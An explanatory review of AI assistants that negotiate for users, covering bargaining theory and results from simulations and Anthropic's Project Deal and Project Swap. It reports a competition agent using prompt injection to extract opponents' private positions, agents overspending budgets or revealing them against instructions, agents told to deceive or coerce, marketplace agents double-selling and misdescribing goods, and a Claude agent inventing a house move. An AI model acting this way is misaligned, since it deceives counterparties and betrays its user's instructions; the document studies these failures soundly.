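# Personal AI assistants that negotiate with each other on behalf of their users

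## The scenario, and what theory says about it

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that acts for one person. It can answer questions, send messages, make offers and close deals. Developers build these assistants on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and connect them to a web browser, an email account or a means of payment. When two people want different things and each leaves the matter to an assistant, the assistants have to settle it with each other. They might negotiate the price of a used bicycle or a hotel room, or the time of a meeting.

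Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, place the turning point in late 2025, when agents began to carry out online tasks they previously couldn't. They think the main obstacle now is that websites may block agents almost at will. They hope agents will give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from brokers and lawyers. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants that bargain for their users, covers 18 everyday negotiations. In 13 of them the other side is an institution, as with flight-delay compensation, a rent renewal or a medical bill. In the other five it is another private person, such as someone buying a used item or subletting a room.

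In April 2025, Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for how AI agents find one another and exchange messages. More than 150 organisations have adopted it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) points out that the protocol does not address whether the resulting bargain is efficient or fair.

### Two assistants and one room

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (September 2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind described markets in which AI agents trade with one another faster than people can follow. They expected personal assistants to be among the first to use these markets, and one of their examples is booking a holiday.

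Users A and B want to go away on the same date, and their tastes overlap enough that their assistants try to book the same accommodation through a third agent. Each assistant also has its user's general preferences and a list of other errands. Perhaps A cares most about the beach and needs a hotel with a gym, while B would rather have good public transport. The assistants bid, and each can yield on some preferences in return for compensation. If A's assistant yields, B's assistant pays it in a virtual currency that circulates among agents, and A's assistant can later spend the credits on an errand that matters more to A.

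Whether A comes out ahead depends on the size of the payment. Tomašev and colleagues call it "an appropriate amount" and give no figures.

The terms for judging such a payment are easier to explain with a simpler case, in which two assistants negotiate the sale of a used bicycle. The seller is the principal of one assistant, meaning the person it acts for. The buyer, on the other side, is the counterparty. The seller would accept no less than €80, and the buyer would pay no more than €120. Economists call these limits reservation prices, and each depends on what the person could get elsewhere. Any price between them leaves both people better off than no deal, and this range is called the zone of possible agreement. The €40 between the limits is the surplus, the value that the deal creates. At a price of €90, the seller gets €10 of the surplus and the buyer gets €30.

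If the seller's minimum were €130, there would be no such zone, and both assistants should walk away. A high rate of closed deals is therefore poor evidence that an assistant serves its user. Total surplus is not much better as a measure, because it is €40 whether the price is €81 or €119. Within the zone, each euro one user gains is a euro the other loses. When a negotiation covers several issues, the assistants can also increase the surplus. If A hardly needs the gym but cares a great deal about the beach, A's assistant can give up the gym in exchange for the beach.

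### Whose interests the assistant serves

All this assumes that the assistant knows its user's limits and bargains in the user's interest. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want, gives reasons to doubt both assumptions.

People rarely state their preferences in full. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, distinguishes a user's immediate request from the goal behind it and from standards the user would never think to mention. Someone who asks for a beach hotel under €150 might gladly pay €170 for a quiet one. The assistant can ask about such preferences, but its choice of questions also affects what it recommends. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a shopping assistant that asks mainly about the feature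 on which a sponsored product excels. Even if the user answers truthfully and the recommendation follows from the answers, the user can end up with a worse product because the assistant didn't ask about a feature that mattered more. The test uses synthetic cases and does not measure real shoppers' losses.

An assistant with perfect information might still concede too early. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, which can make the models more agreeable but less accurate. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that this tendency could also lead an agent to concede early or accept the other side's framing of the bargain. The user would have trouble noticing, because a buyer whose assistant pays €119 for a bicycle doesn't learn that the seller would have accepted €85.

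The assistant's developer has interests too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among four parties (the AI agent, the user, the developer and society) and counts it as a failure if an assistant manipulates the user to serve the developer's goals. An assistant whose developer earned a commission from one hotel chain would be an obvious worry. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) goes further and argues that a developer breaches a duty of loyalty if it lets its interest in keeping users engaged shape the product against the users' own interests, even if no one is harmed. Correcting the model's answers would not fix this, since the developer would have the same conflict of interest when it made its next decision.

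Anthropic and OpenAI address the conflict differently in their documents. Anthropic uses "principal" more broadly, to cover Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users, in roughly descending order of trust. Users have some protections that those businesses cannot override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for its models, describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Both are statements of intent, and users have no way to check whether an assistant followed them in a particular negotiation.

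Askell and colleagues are unusually specific about what an assistant owes the other side. They address the case where Claude negotiates for one person against an AI agent, possibly another copy of Claude, that represents someone else. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party "but without representing their interests in the negotiation". It should treat instructions from the other agent as information rather than orders. On a natural reading, a buyer's assistant may keep quiet about its €120 limit but may not claim that the limit is €90.

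Even if every assistant met all these demands, two loyal, honest and well-informed assistants could still represent users who want the same room, and loyalty doesn't determine how to divide a surplus between two users.

### Equal budgets and the envy test

Tomašev and colleagues look for such a rule in the work of Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher. Dworkin imagined people on a desert island who have to share out everything on it. As *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* summarises the idea, they hold an auction in which everyone starts with the same means, and they keep dividing the lots until the market clears and nobody wants to run it again. The result should pass what Dworkin called the envy test, which requires that nobody prefer another person's bundle of goods and money to their own. Envy here means only that preference, not resentment. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets,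 and Well-being* (2018), a set of lecture notes, describes the argument as surprising because it defends markets in the name of equality.

All bidders have the same budget and face the same prices, so each could have bought what any other bought. Any bidder who bought something else preferred it. This argument assumes that bidders know what they want and that no single bidder can influence prices.

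In the DeepMind proposal, users receive equal amounts of agent currency, and their assistants bid, with permission, in auctions for shared resources such as computing power, data or priority in a queue. Larger bids may need the user's approval. Because one person could pose as many people and collect extra budgets, the proposal suggests requiring proof that each account belongs to a distinct human being. It also allows that people might exchange agent currency for ordinary money, under rules that protect the currency's purpose. Those rules would have to be strict, since budgets would no longer be equal if richer users could buy more currency.

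The holiday example shows what the test requires. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Each user has 100 credits. Above the hotel's normal price, the room is worth 30 credits to A and 50 to B, and neither has a prior claim to it. B takes the room and pays A a sum *p*.

A now holds 100 + *p* credits. B holds the room and 100 − *p* credits, which A values at 130 − *p* in total. A does not envy B as long as 100 + *p* is at least 130 − *p*, so *p* must be at least 15. B values the room and the remaining credits at 150 − *p* and A's credits at 100 + *p*, so B does not envy A as long as *p* is at most 25.

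| Payment *p* | A's own bundle | B's bundle, as A values it | B's own bundle | A's bundle, as B values it | Who envies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 125 | 145 | 105 | A |
| 20 | 120 | 110 | 130 | 120 | nobody |
| 35 | 135 | 95 | 115 | 135 | B |

The two users' own bundles add up to 250 credits in every row, so total value does not distinguish these outcomes. If the users would otherwise toss a coin for the room, A's chance is worth 15 credits and B's is worth 25, so the range from 15 to 25 runs from the lowest payment A should accept to the highest B should make.

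The first row illustrates the main objection that Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge: more capable agents may bid more cleverly, and an unfair contest is unlikely to produce a fair outcome. Here A's weaker assistant settled for 5 credits, even though both users began with 100. They describe the auction's results as insensitive to what people start out with, but one person may start out with a better assistant. Dworkin faced a similar problem with talent and health, which no auction of goods can equalize, so he added a hypothetical insurance scheme.

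The envy test does at least expose the bad deal if someone applies it to A's real preferences. The paper gives two versions of the test. The first requires that no user prefers another user's bundle, and the second that no AI agent acting for a user does. The second version is reliable only if the assistants know their users' preferences. Suppose A's assistant wrongly values the room at 10 credits. It then values B's bundle at 105, exactly what A holds, so the deal passes the second version, even though A would value B's bundle at 125.

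How much skill matters also depends on the procedure. In a rising auction for this room, with the payment going to the seller, A's assistant would only have to stop bidding at 30. B would get the room for about 30 credits and keep 70. A values the room plus 70 credits at 100, the same as A's own unspent budget. Even a clumsy bidder may do little damage in an auction this simple. Albayaydh and Zhao ran a sealed-bid auction in which the best strategy is to bid one's true value. One model did so in all 30 trials. Another did so in about 3% of them, but its bids were usually close, and the item went to the right bidder every time. A stronger agent has far more opportunity to use its skill in private bargaining over compensation, and probably also in a market where each assistant has to spread one budget over many errands.

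Tomašev and colleagues' other objection concerns people who take no part. If the example included a third traveller, who had no assistant and would value the room at 60 credits, A and B could still agree on a payment of 20 and pass the envy test between themselves, leaving out the person who wanted the room most. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people who have no agent, or would rather not use one, will need some additional mechanism, but they do not design it.

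*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this could affect many people. An agent on the market is of little use to someone who cannot afford it, finds it hard to operate or does not speak a language it handles well. People who do have agents also differ in how good their agents are and how many they can run. The paper discusses "universal basic agency" as one remedy, which would treat access to a sufficiently good agent as something every citizen is owed as a matter of justice. This would let the third traveller take part in the auction, but it would not give A an assistant as good as B's, because the proposal sets a minimum and lets others have better agents or more of them.

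### High-frequency negotiation

Losing 10 credits on one holiday matters little to a user, but Tomašev and colleagues worry more about repetition. They coin the term "high-frequency negotiation" by analogy with high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. People seldom haggle because it takes time and patience. Assistants could haggle constantly over almost everything, and if more rounds brought better deals, each user would have a reason to want more. Tomašev and colleagues also see a benefit, since the extra computing would go into working out what people want and finding terms they can agree on.

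The number of negotiations would also multiply any agent quality gap, the difference in users' results caused by their assistants running on stronger or weaker models. If A's assistant does one credit worse than a fair split each time, A loses 20 credits over 20 negotiations a year and may never notice, but at 20 negotiations a day the loss is 7,300 credits a year. In early tests by Zhu and colleagues, stronger agents got better deals for their users. Tomašev and colleagues cite these tests and fear that people with more money will buy better agents, which will bring them still more money, until the advantage hardens into something like a class structure.

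The loop continues only if the gap between agents usually favors the same people and if spending more money keeps buying an advantage. Neither condition is certain. Sharp and colleagues expect premium agents to offer stronger reasoning and faster responses, but they think a cheaper "good-enough" agent may suffice for most everyday uses if the gains from extra capability taper off. Widely available agents could even narrow existing gaps, for instance by flagging deceptive prices to people who now have nobody to do so. But when two assistants bargain, the difference between them matters, and an agent good enough to fill in a form may still lose to a better one when negotiating a price.

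All of this is theoretical. *Virtual Agent Economies* contains no experiment. It says that "a purely theoretical approach is insufficient" and calls for supervised pilots on limited problems, such as running the energy grid of a university campus. Nearly a year later, the August 2026 version of Sharp and colleagues' paper still described automated negotiation as "largely unmeasured".

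## Laboratory tests with simulated users

Most measurements of automated negotiation come from simulations, although a few trials, such as Anthropic's Project Deal, have involved real people and goods. Researchers invent a buyer and a seller, decide the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, and give each limit to the assistant negotiating for that side. Because they chose both reservation prices, they can calculate exactly how the two assistants divided the surplus. That is rarely possible with real users, who may not know their exact limits and have reasons to hide them.

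A simulated user's preferences are complete, fixed and already in the assistant's instructions, so the assistant doesn't have to find out what the user wants. These tests can show what an assistant does with a limit it knows, but not whether it would discover that its user would rather lose €5 on a bicycle than spend an afternoon haggling with a neighbour.

### Nine models and fifty products

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, ran the early tests behind Tomašev and colleagues' worry about unequal agents. They had each of nine models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, buy from and sell to every model, including itself. The agents negotiated over 50 real products, which included electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers had estimated with another model, and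 only the buyer's agent knew the budget.

The buyer's agent negotiated for each product under five budgets: 120% of the retail price, the retail price, the midpoint between retail and wholesale, the wholesale cost, and 80% of the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no price is acceptable to both sides, so the correct result is no sale. The buyer's agent made the first offer, and the talks could last up to 30 rounds.

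The seller's model affected the price much more than the buyer's did. With GPT-3.5 buying, the average discount from the retail price varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling. With GPT-3.5 selling, changing the buyer's model changed the discount by at most 2.6 points. One likely reason is that both sides knew the retail price. A weak buying agent will usually pay about that much, while a weak selling agent can give away the whole profit margin.

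Zhu and colleagues also measured the gap in money. In the baseline, where DeepSeek-R1, one of their strongest models, acted for both sides, the average discount was 6.1%. With GPT-3.5 buying instead, the discount fell to 3.0% and the buyer paid about 2% more. With GPT-3.5 selling, it rose to 17.4% and the seller received 14% less. The 14% is the drop in the sale price, although they describe it as lost profit. Profit would have fallen by a larger percentage, because the seller's costs stayed the same. The comparison covers 39 cases that every pairing completed. The average payment in the baseline was about $1.4 million, so real estate must account for most of the money. The buyer's extra 2% on a payment that size is about $30,000.

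Some agents also broke their instructions by going over budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while six of the nine models stayed below 3%. Agents overspent only when the user's budget was below the retail price. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer who had $500 for an iPhone that usually costs $1,000, and whose agent agreed to pay $900.

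When budgets were generous, some agents paid more than the retail price, often because the buyer's agent had revealed the budget when the seller's agent asked, despite being instructed not to. Others accepted the first price within budget. Average discounts shrank as budgets grew, and were nearly nine points lower with the largest budget than with the smallest. Part of that difference arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. Still, Zhu and colleagues reasonably worry that an assistant able to see its user's bank balance might bargain less hard if the balance is high.

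Deadlock mainly affected weaker models with low budgets. They kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named a final one, until the rounds ran out.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because all nine models date from 2025 or earlier. The gap between GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 is a poor guide to the gap between two assistants that people might use today. The comparison within one model family may remain more relevant. Among six versions of Qwen2.5, the larger ones generally got better deals both as buyers and as sellers.

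### One model, 451 sets of instructions

Two assistants running on the same model can bargain differently if their instructions differ. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues tested this with an international competition, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). The 278 entrants controlled only the prompt, the written instructions an agent follows. The organisers ran all 451 agents on one model with the same settings, so differences in the results came from the prompts and chance.

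The competition took place in February 2025, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Entrants practised on exercises such as the sale of a used lamp and submitted prompts that had to work in scenarios they hadn't seen. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The whole competition included 180,098 negotiations.

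Vaccaro and colleagues used another model to score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). Across all negotiations, warmer agents gained more for their own side because they reached agreement more often, although they earned fewer points when they made a deal. Dominant agents got better terms when they made a deal but were more likely to end without one.

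A user's choice of agent should depend on what the user loses if the talks fail. A tenant who has found only one suitable flat has more reason to want a warm agent than a tenant with five to choose from. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may also matter less when the other side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating anyway.

An agent can be both warm and dominant. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one that was told to behave like a therapist and then use everything it learned to get the best possible terms. It was good at both reaching deals and claiming value. Another agent, told to be ruthless, claimed little value because its counterparties kept walking away. Before each negotiation, the overall winner worked out its goals, the importance of each issue and when to walk away.

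The entrants chose how warm to make their agents, so the results don't establish that warmth caused the better outcomes. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. A better test would compare prompts that differ only in warmth.

One of the agents most successful at claiming value used prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI system follow someone other than the person it represents. It got opposing agents to disclose private information about their positions. Those agents rated the experience among the worst in the competition, which hurt its overall ranking but would do little to help a user whose assistant had revealed their reservation price.

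### How much of the surplus the user gets

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a set of tests published in May 2026, measures outcome optimality, the share of the available value that an assistant secures for its user. Within the zone of possible agreement, the best result for the user scores 1 and the best for the counterparty scores 0. Unlike a discount from the retail price, this score reflects how much lower the seller would have gone.

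Suppose the buyer would pay up to €100, the seller would accept €80, and they agree on €98:

(100 − 98) / (100 − 80) = 0.10

The buyer gets €2 of the €20 surplus. By the same measure, the seller's agent would score 0.90.

The second part of the benchmark concerns meeting times. Each time slot is worth between 0 and 1 to the user, and the other person has opposite preferences. If the slots free on both calendars are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to the user, booking the 0.5 slot scores (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.43.

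An assistant can also get a good result by luck, such as by accepting a first offer that happens to be generous. Microsoft therefore adds a second measure, due diligence, which compares each of the assistant's decisions with what a fixed "reasonable agent" procedure would have done. The procedure gathers relevant information, opens with a position that favours the user, and concedes only when better options have run out. The score is the share of decisions that match, so it could undervalue an assistant that found a good but unusual strategy.

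Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the user's assistant. Gemini 3 Flash always played the other side, and each negotiation lasted at most ten rounds. The assistants completed nearly every task, but in the marketplace all four had outcome scores at or near zero, which in the example means paying €100 or just under. GPT-4.1 scored below 0.5 on both measures in 95% of the marketplace tasks. The other three usually bargained diligently, by Microsoft's definition, but still got poor prices.

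The assistants did better at negotiating meeting times. Every model combined a good outcome with a good process in more than half of these tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 90%, although average outcomes were still below the midpoint. Telling GPT-5.4 to check all its sources and press for the best possible result raised its outcome score by 0.21 for meetings and by 0.12 for purchases, which is worth €2.40 on a €20 surplus. The same instructions barely improved GPT-4.1's scores.

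The buyer's role probably explains much of the marketplace scores. Gemini 3 Flash did badly as a buyer even when the seller was also Gemini 3 Flash, so a gap between models cannot be the reason. In those negotiations, the seller's agent took almost the whole surplus. The seller always made the first offer, at a price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer's agent had to bring the price down before any deal was acceptable. If it accepted the first price within its limit, it would score close to zero.

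Other simulations also suggest that agents settle quickly. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' assistants dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. The assistants favoured the first proposal so strongly that responding fast gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Microsoft reports that agents accepted the first proposal up to 93% of the time. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which compared models with human negotiators, found that models tend to anchor at the extremes of the zone of possible agreement, whatever their bargaining power. If both agents start that way, the price depends largely on which one gives in. Swapping the roles or letting the buyer make the first offer would help separate the effect of an agent's skill from that of its position, but Microsoft reports neither test.

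Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) later adapted the same marketplace test in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* and scored it with the same formula. In their version, GPT-4.1 scored 0.804 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.985, though two other newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, scored below GPT-4.1. The seller still opened at a price unfavourable to the buyer, so a high first offer cannot fully explain the near-zero scores in the original test. The seller's model or instructions may also matter. Since GPT-4.1 can score near zero in one simulation and 0.8 in another, neither number is a good estimate of what it would achieve for a real buyer.

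This experiment mainly tested whether developers can train an assistant to stand up for its user. Hua and colleagues took a small model of four billion parameters and showed it examples of bargaining. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a reward for good results. Its score in the marketplace rose from 0.174 to 0.838. Separate versions trained for six kinds of negotiation averaged 0.619, up from 0.389 and about level with GPT-4.1. These results suggest that targeted training could narrow the agent quality gap for users who can't afford the largest models.

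It is less encouraging for the people on the other side. In price bargaining, any gain for the trained agent is a loss for its counterparty. For two games about dividing items, Hua and colleagues used as a reference point the most a player could get from an efficient division that passes an envy test, but the reward keeps rising beyond that point. The reward also depends only on the final outcome, so an agent that won by lying would earn as much as one that won honestly.

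### What assistants reveal, and whether they tell the truth

Some disclosure is necessary even when the assistants are trying to cooperate. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), groups of five assistants scheduled meetings, and each could see only its own user's calendar. An assistant might have to move an existing errand to make room, and in half of the tasks some errands were more disruptive to move than others. The researchers found no leaks of private event details, such as the reason for a medical appointment, though the prompts had restricted such disclosures. But the assistants revealed a good deal about when their users were busy.

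Revealing little could also hurt the user. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little and mentioned its user's constraints, or how hard errands were to move, much less often than other models did (6.3% against 29.2%). When some errands were harder to move than others, its users had the most avoidable disruption, and the burden was shared least evenly. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less about its users' calendars but had the most even distribution, so protecting privacy need not make the outcome less fair. Zou and colleagues assume that assistants report truthfully. An assistant that exaggerated how hard an errand was to move could push the disruption onto someone else.

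*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested what happens when one assistant negotiates unfairly. In its scheduling test, two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. When the first assistant was told to negotiate fairly, it won its user's preferred slot in 2.7% of runs. The researchers then told it to use persuasion, deception or coercion (threats and penalties).

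| Instruction to the first assistant | Won its user's preferred slot | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

The coercion runs had a shorter time limit, which may have increased the number that ended without a deal. In the persuasion runs, many negotiations broke down because the first assistant turned down a compromise from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which acted for the second user. Deception worked better for the first user and left the second user worse off. Smith and colleagues ordered the first assistant to deceive, so the result shows how vulnerable the other assistant was but not how often assistants would lie unprompted.

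*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents. Each of five models controlled 20 agents for a week, with instructions to describe goods truthfully and list only items they owned. All five models still promised the same item to more than one buyer. Some of this may have been poor bookkeeping, because the platform didn't reserve an item once a seller had accepted an offer. When the researchers added sales targets and deadlines, the number of such attempts rose from 71 to 107.

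Wang and colleagues also told the agents to exploit other traders. The share of sellers' agreed deals in which the item was unavailable or its condition overstated rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. The models differed widely. The share rose from 13.9% to 55.5% for GPT-5.4, but only from 13.1% to 16.2% for GPT-5.5. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly because sellers sold things they had never had. The researchers then recalculated the earnings, assuming that buyers who inspected the goods would refuse a bad deal. The weekly averages became $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to exploit, a difference of about 50 cents.

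## Trials with real people and real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested assistants on behalf of real people, whose preferences had not been scripted in advance. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office volunteered to let Claude agents trade their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Each agent received these answers as its instructions and had $100 to spend. After the experiment, the company gave each person a gift card for $100, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

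The agents traded for a week on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A program gave them turns in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents never went back to their users for approval, so no user intervened when a negotiation went badly. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. Each deal involves two people, so the average participant took part in about five. The employees then met and handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. The agents negotiated in ordinary language, with no set protocol for making offers.

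### The same market four times

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people, goods and interviews. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, and participants learned which market was real only after a survey.

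The random assignment is the most valuable part of the design. People who pay for a better assistant probably differ from people who don't. They may own nicer things or care more about money, and a simple comparison of the two groups would mix those differences with the effect of the model. Here chance decided who got Opus. Many people also had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare how the same person, with the same goods to sell, did with each model.

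For prices, Anthropic compared each item with itself. Among 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, the price was $3.64 higher on average when Opus was selling. A second estimate used all 782 deals from the four markets and separated the seller's model from the buyer's:

price = the item's usual price + an adjustment for the market + $2.68 if Opus sells − $2.45 if Opus buys

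The table gives the main results. The p-value is the probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
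| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The median item cost $12, so either price effect was about a fifth of a typical sale. Someone who made five deals through Haiku would have been about $13 worse off. The gap was larger in some individual sales. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and came down to $35, while Opus asked $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65.

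The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. Its comparison of the prices Opus sellers got from different buyers needs more caution. They averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but with the item held constant, the buyer's estimated effect is less than half of that $5.55 gap. Differences in the goods sold probably account for much of the rest.

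By the same estimates, giving both sides Opus instead of Haiku would raise the price by only 23 cents, because the seller's gain and the buyer's saving nearly cancel. A user gains from an upgrade when the other side hasn't made one, which is how an arms race in assistants would start. There is little sign that the extra deals Opus agents made in the mixed markets benefited everyone. Some may have been deals that Haiku agents lost, and the real all-Opus market had 186 deals, compared with an average of about 199 in the other three.

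The evidence of a gap between Opus and Haiku comes from copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. The real market used only Opus, so nobody was actually worse off for having Haiku. The copies still provide better evidence than a simulation with invented users, because the belongings and wishes were real and the participants didn't know which market's trades would be carried out.

### Whether users noticed

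Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets before telling them which was real, and asked them to rate individual deals and rank the four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 69 participants, 61 answered the ranking questions.

Participants gave deals made by Opus agents an average fairness rating of 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. The ratings ran from 1 to 7, and a score at either end meant that one side had got a raw deal. An average near 4 could mean that every deal was fair, or that many deals were lopsided in opposite directions and their ratings cancelled out. Satisfaction ratings, which are easier to interpret, were about 0.2 points higher for Opus deals on a seven-point scale, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.378).

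The ranking gives the most direct comparison. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage, which may be right, but a sample of 28 is too small to establish it. If nobody could tell the difference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would occur about a third of the time. The split is also consistent with a clear majority preferring Opus, since the share among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. The result would have been statistically significant if 20 of the 28 had preferred their Opus result. Even if 70% of all users did, a group this small would reach that number only about half the time.

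Some people may have noticed a loss without minding it. Participants ranked whole collections of things, and someone who got the books they wanted may not have cared about paying $2.45 more for one of them. But the survey made comparison unusually easy by showing participants both results. If people struggle to spot the gap there, they are unlikely to spot it at home, where they see only one result.

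Participants liked the service, and 46% told Anthropic they would pay for an agent like this. The participants had volunteered to let an AI trade their belongings, so the share among the general public could be much lower.

### What a short interview leaves out

One participant arrived to collect his purchases and found that his agent had bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The choice matched his taste, but the agent didn't know he had one and couldn't ask him before closing the deal. The price hardly matters in a case like this, and a measure based on surplus would miss the problem if he had told the agent he would pay that much for a snowboard.

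In another failure, an agent gave the other side false information. An employee had offered a free day with her dog, and while her agent and a colleague's agent were arranging it, one of them apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy "moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The colleague still got the day with the dog. But an agent that invents a home move to sound friendly might also invent something about the condition of a car or the reason for a cancelled booking, and its user could be held responsible.

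Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published in September, measured how well an agent understands its user. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade with their colleagues' agents. 201 employees took part, according to the Swedish news article *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026).

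Each participant also ranked ten books. Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's own ranking of the same books, pair by pair. A pair counted as a match if the user and the agent ranked the same book higher. The agents matched their users on 61% of the 45 pairs, or about 27, while guessing would match about half.

Anthropic calls 61% surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though it is only about a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect match. The errors may matter less in practice, because many could involve books the user likes almost equally, and few people would rank ten books the same way twice. Still, an agent that gets nearly four pairs in ten wrong will sometimes give up the book its user wanted and count the trade as a success.

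That helps explain why, by Anthropic's account, the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their users, not because they traded badly. Better bargaining helps only if the agent is after the right book. If an agent wrongly believes that its user would rather have a history of shipping than the crime novel they already hold, a poor negotiator might fail to get the history and leave the user with the novel, while a skilled one will find the one colleague who has the history and persuade that colleague's agent to swap. In a sale, a price limit at least caps the user's loss. A book swap has no such limit, so the outcome depends on how accurately the agent ranks the books.

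A longer interview might help, as might letting the agent ask its user a question when a particular trade comes up. If his agent had asked, the man with two snowboards could have prevented the purchase.

### Hard and soft instructions

People often assume they can make up for a weaker assistant by telling it to bargain harder, and some participants in Project Deal tried this. One told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another, who would soon see his colleagues again, wanted to come across as nice.

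Asking for aggressive tactics made little measurable difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic took that into account, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which could easily be chance. The agents weren't ignoring instructions in general. One user had asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent stayed in character throughout, including when it discussed a plush dog and a second-hand bike.

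This evidence is weaker than the evidence about models. Participants chose their own instructions rather than being assigned them at random, and Claude later read the interviews and decided which ones counted as aggressive. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra found in 2025 that people's prompts did affect how their agents performed. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same in their competition, although entrants were writing detailed strategies to win, which is a much larger intervention than a sentence in a ten-minute interview.

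Project Swap tested instructions more directly. Colliander reports that half of the agents were told to be ruthless and half were told to also look out for everyone getting a book they liked. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. According to Colliander, ruthless agents did 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Haiku to Opus improved results by about six times as much, or roughly 0.12.

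Although the average is small, an agent still has to choose between its own user's interests and the group's. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *Financial Times*, says that some of the cooperative agents knowingly took books their users ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Many users would approve, especially when dealing with colleagues over a paperback, but others would want to be asked first. An agent that made the same concession on a month's rent would be giving away its user's money, and an average of 0.02 on a book-swapping scale is little help in estimating how much.

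The trials make it doubtful that a user with a cheaper model can match users with more expensive ones just by telling it to bargain harder. They don't rule out that a carefully designed prompt would help.

### Colleagues as customers

The participants in both trials were coworkers, which gave them reason to be pleasant and protect their reputations. A stranger selling a faulty laptop would have different incentives. Anthropic acknowledges that its Project Deal participants were self-selected and that the market was not especially competitive or adversarial.

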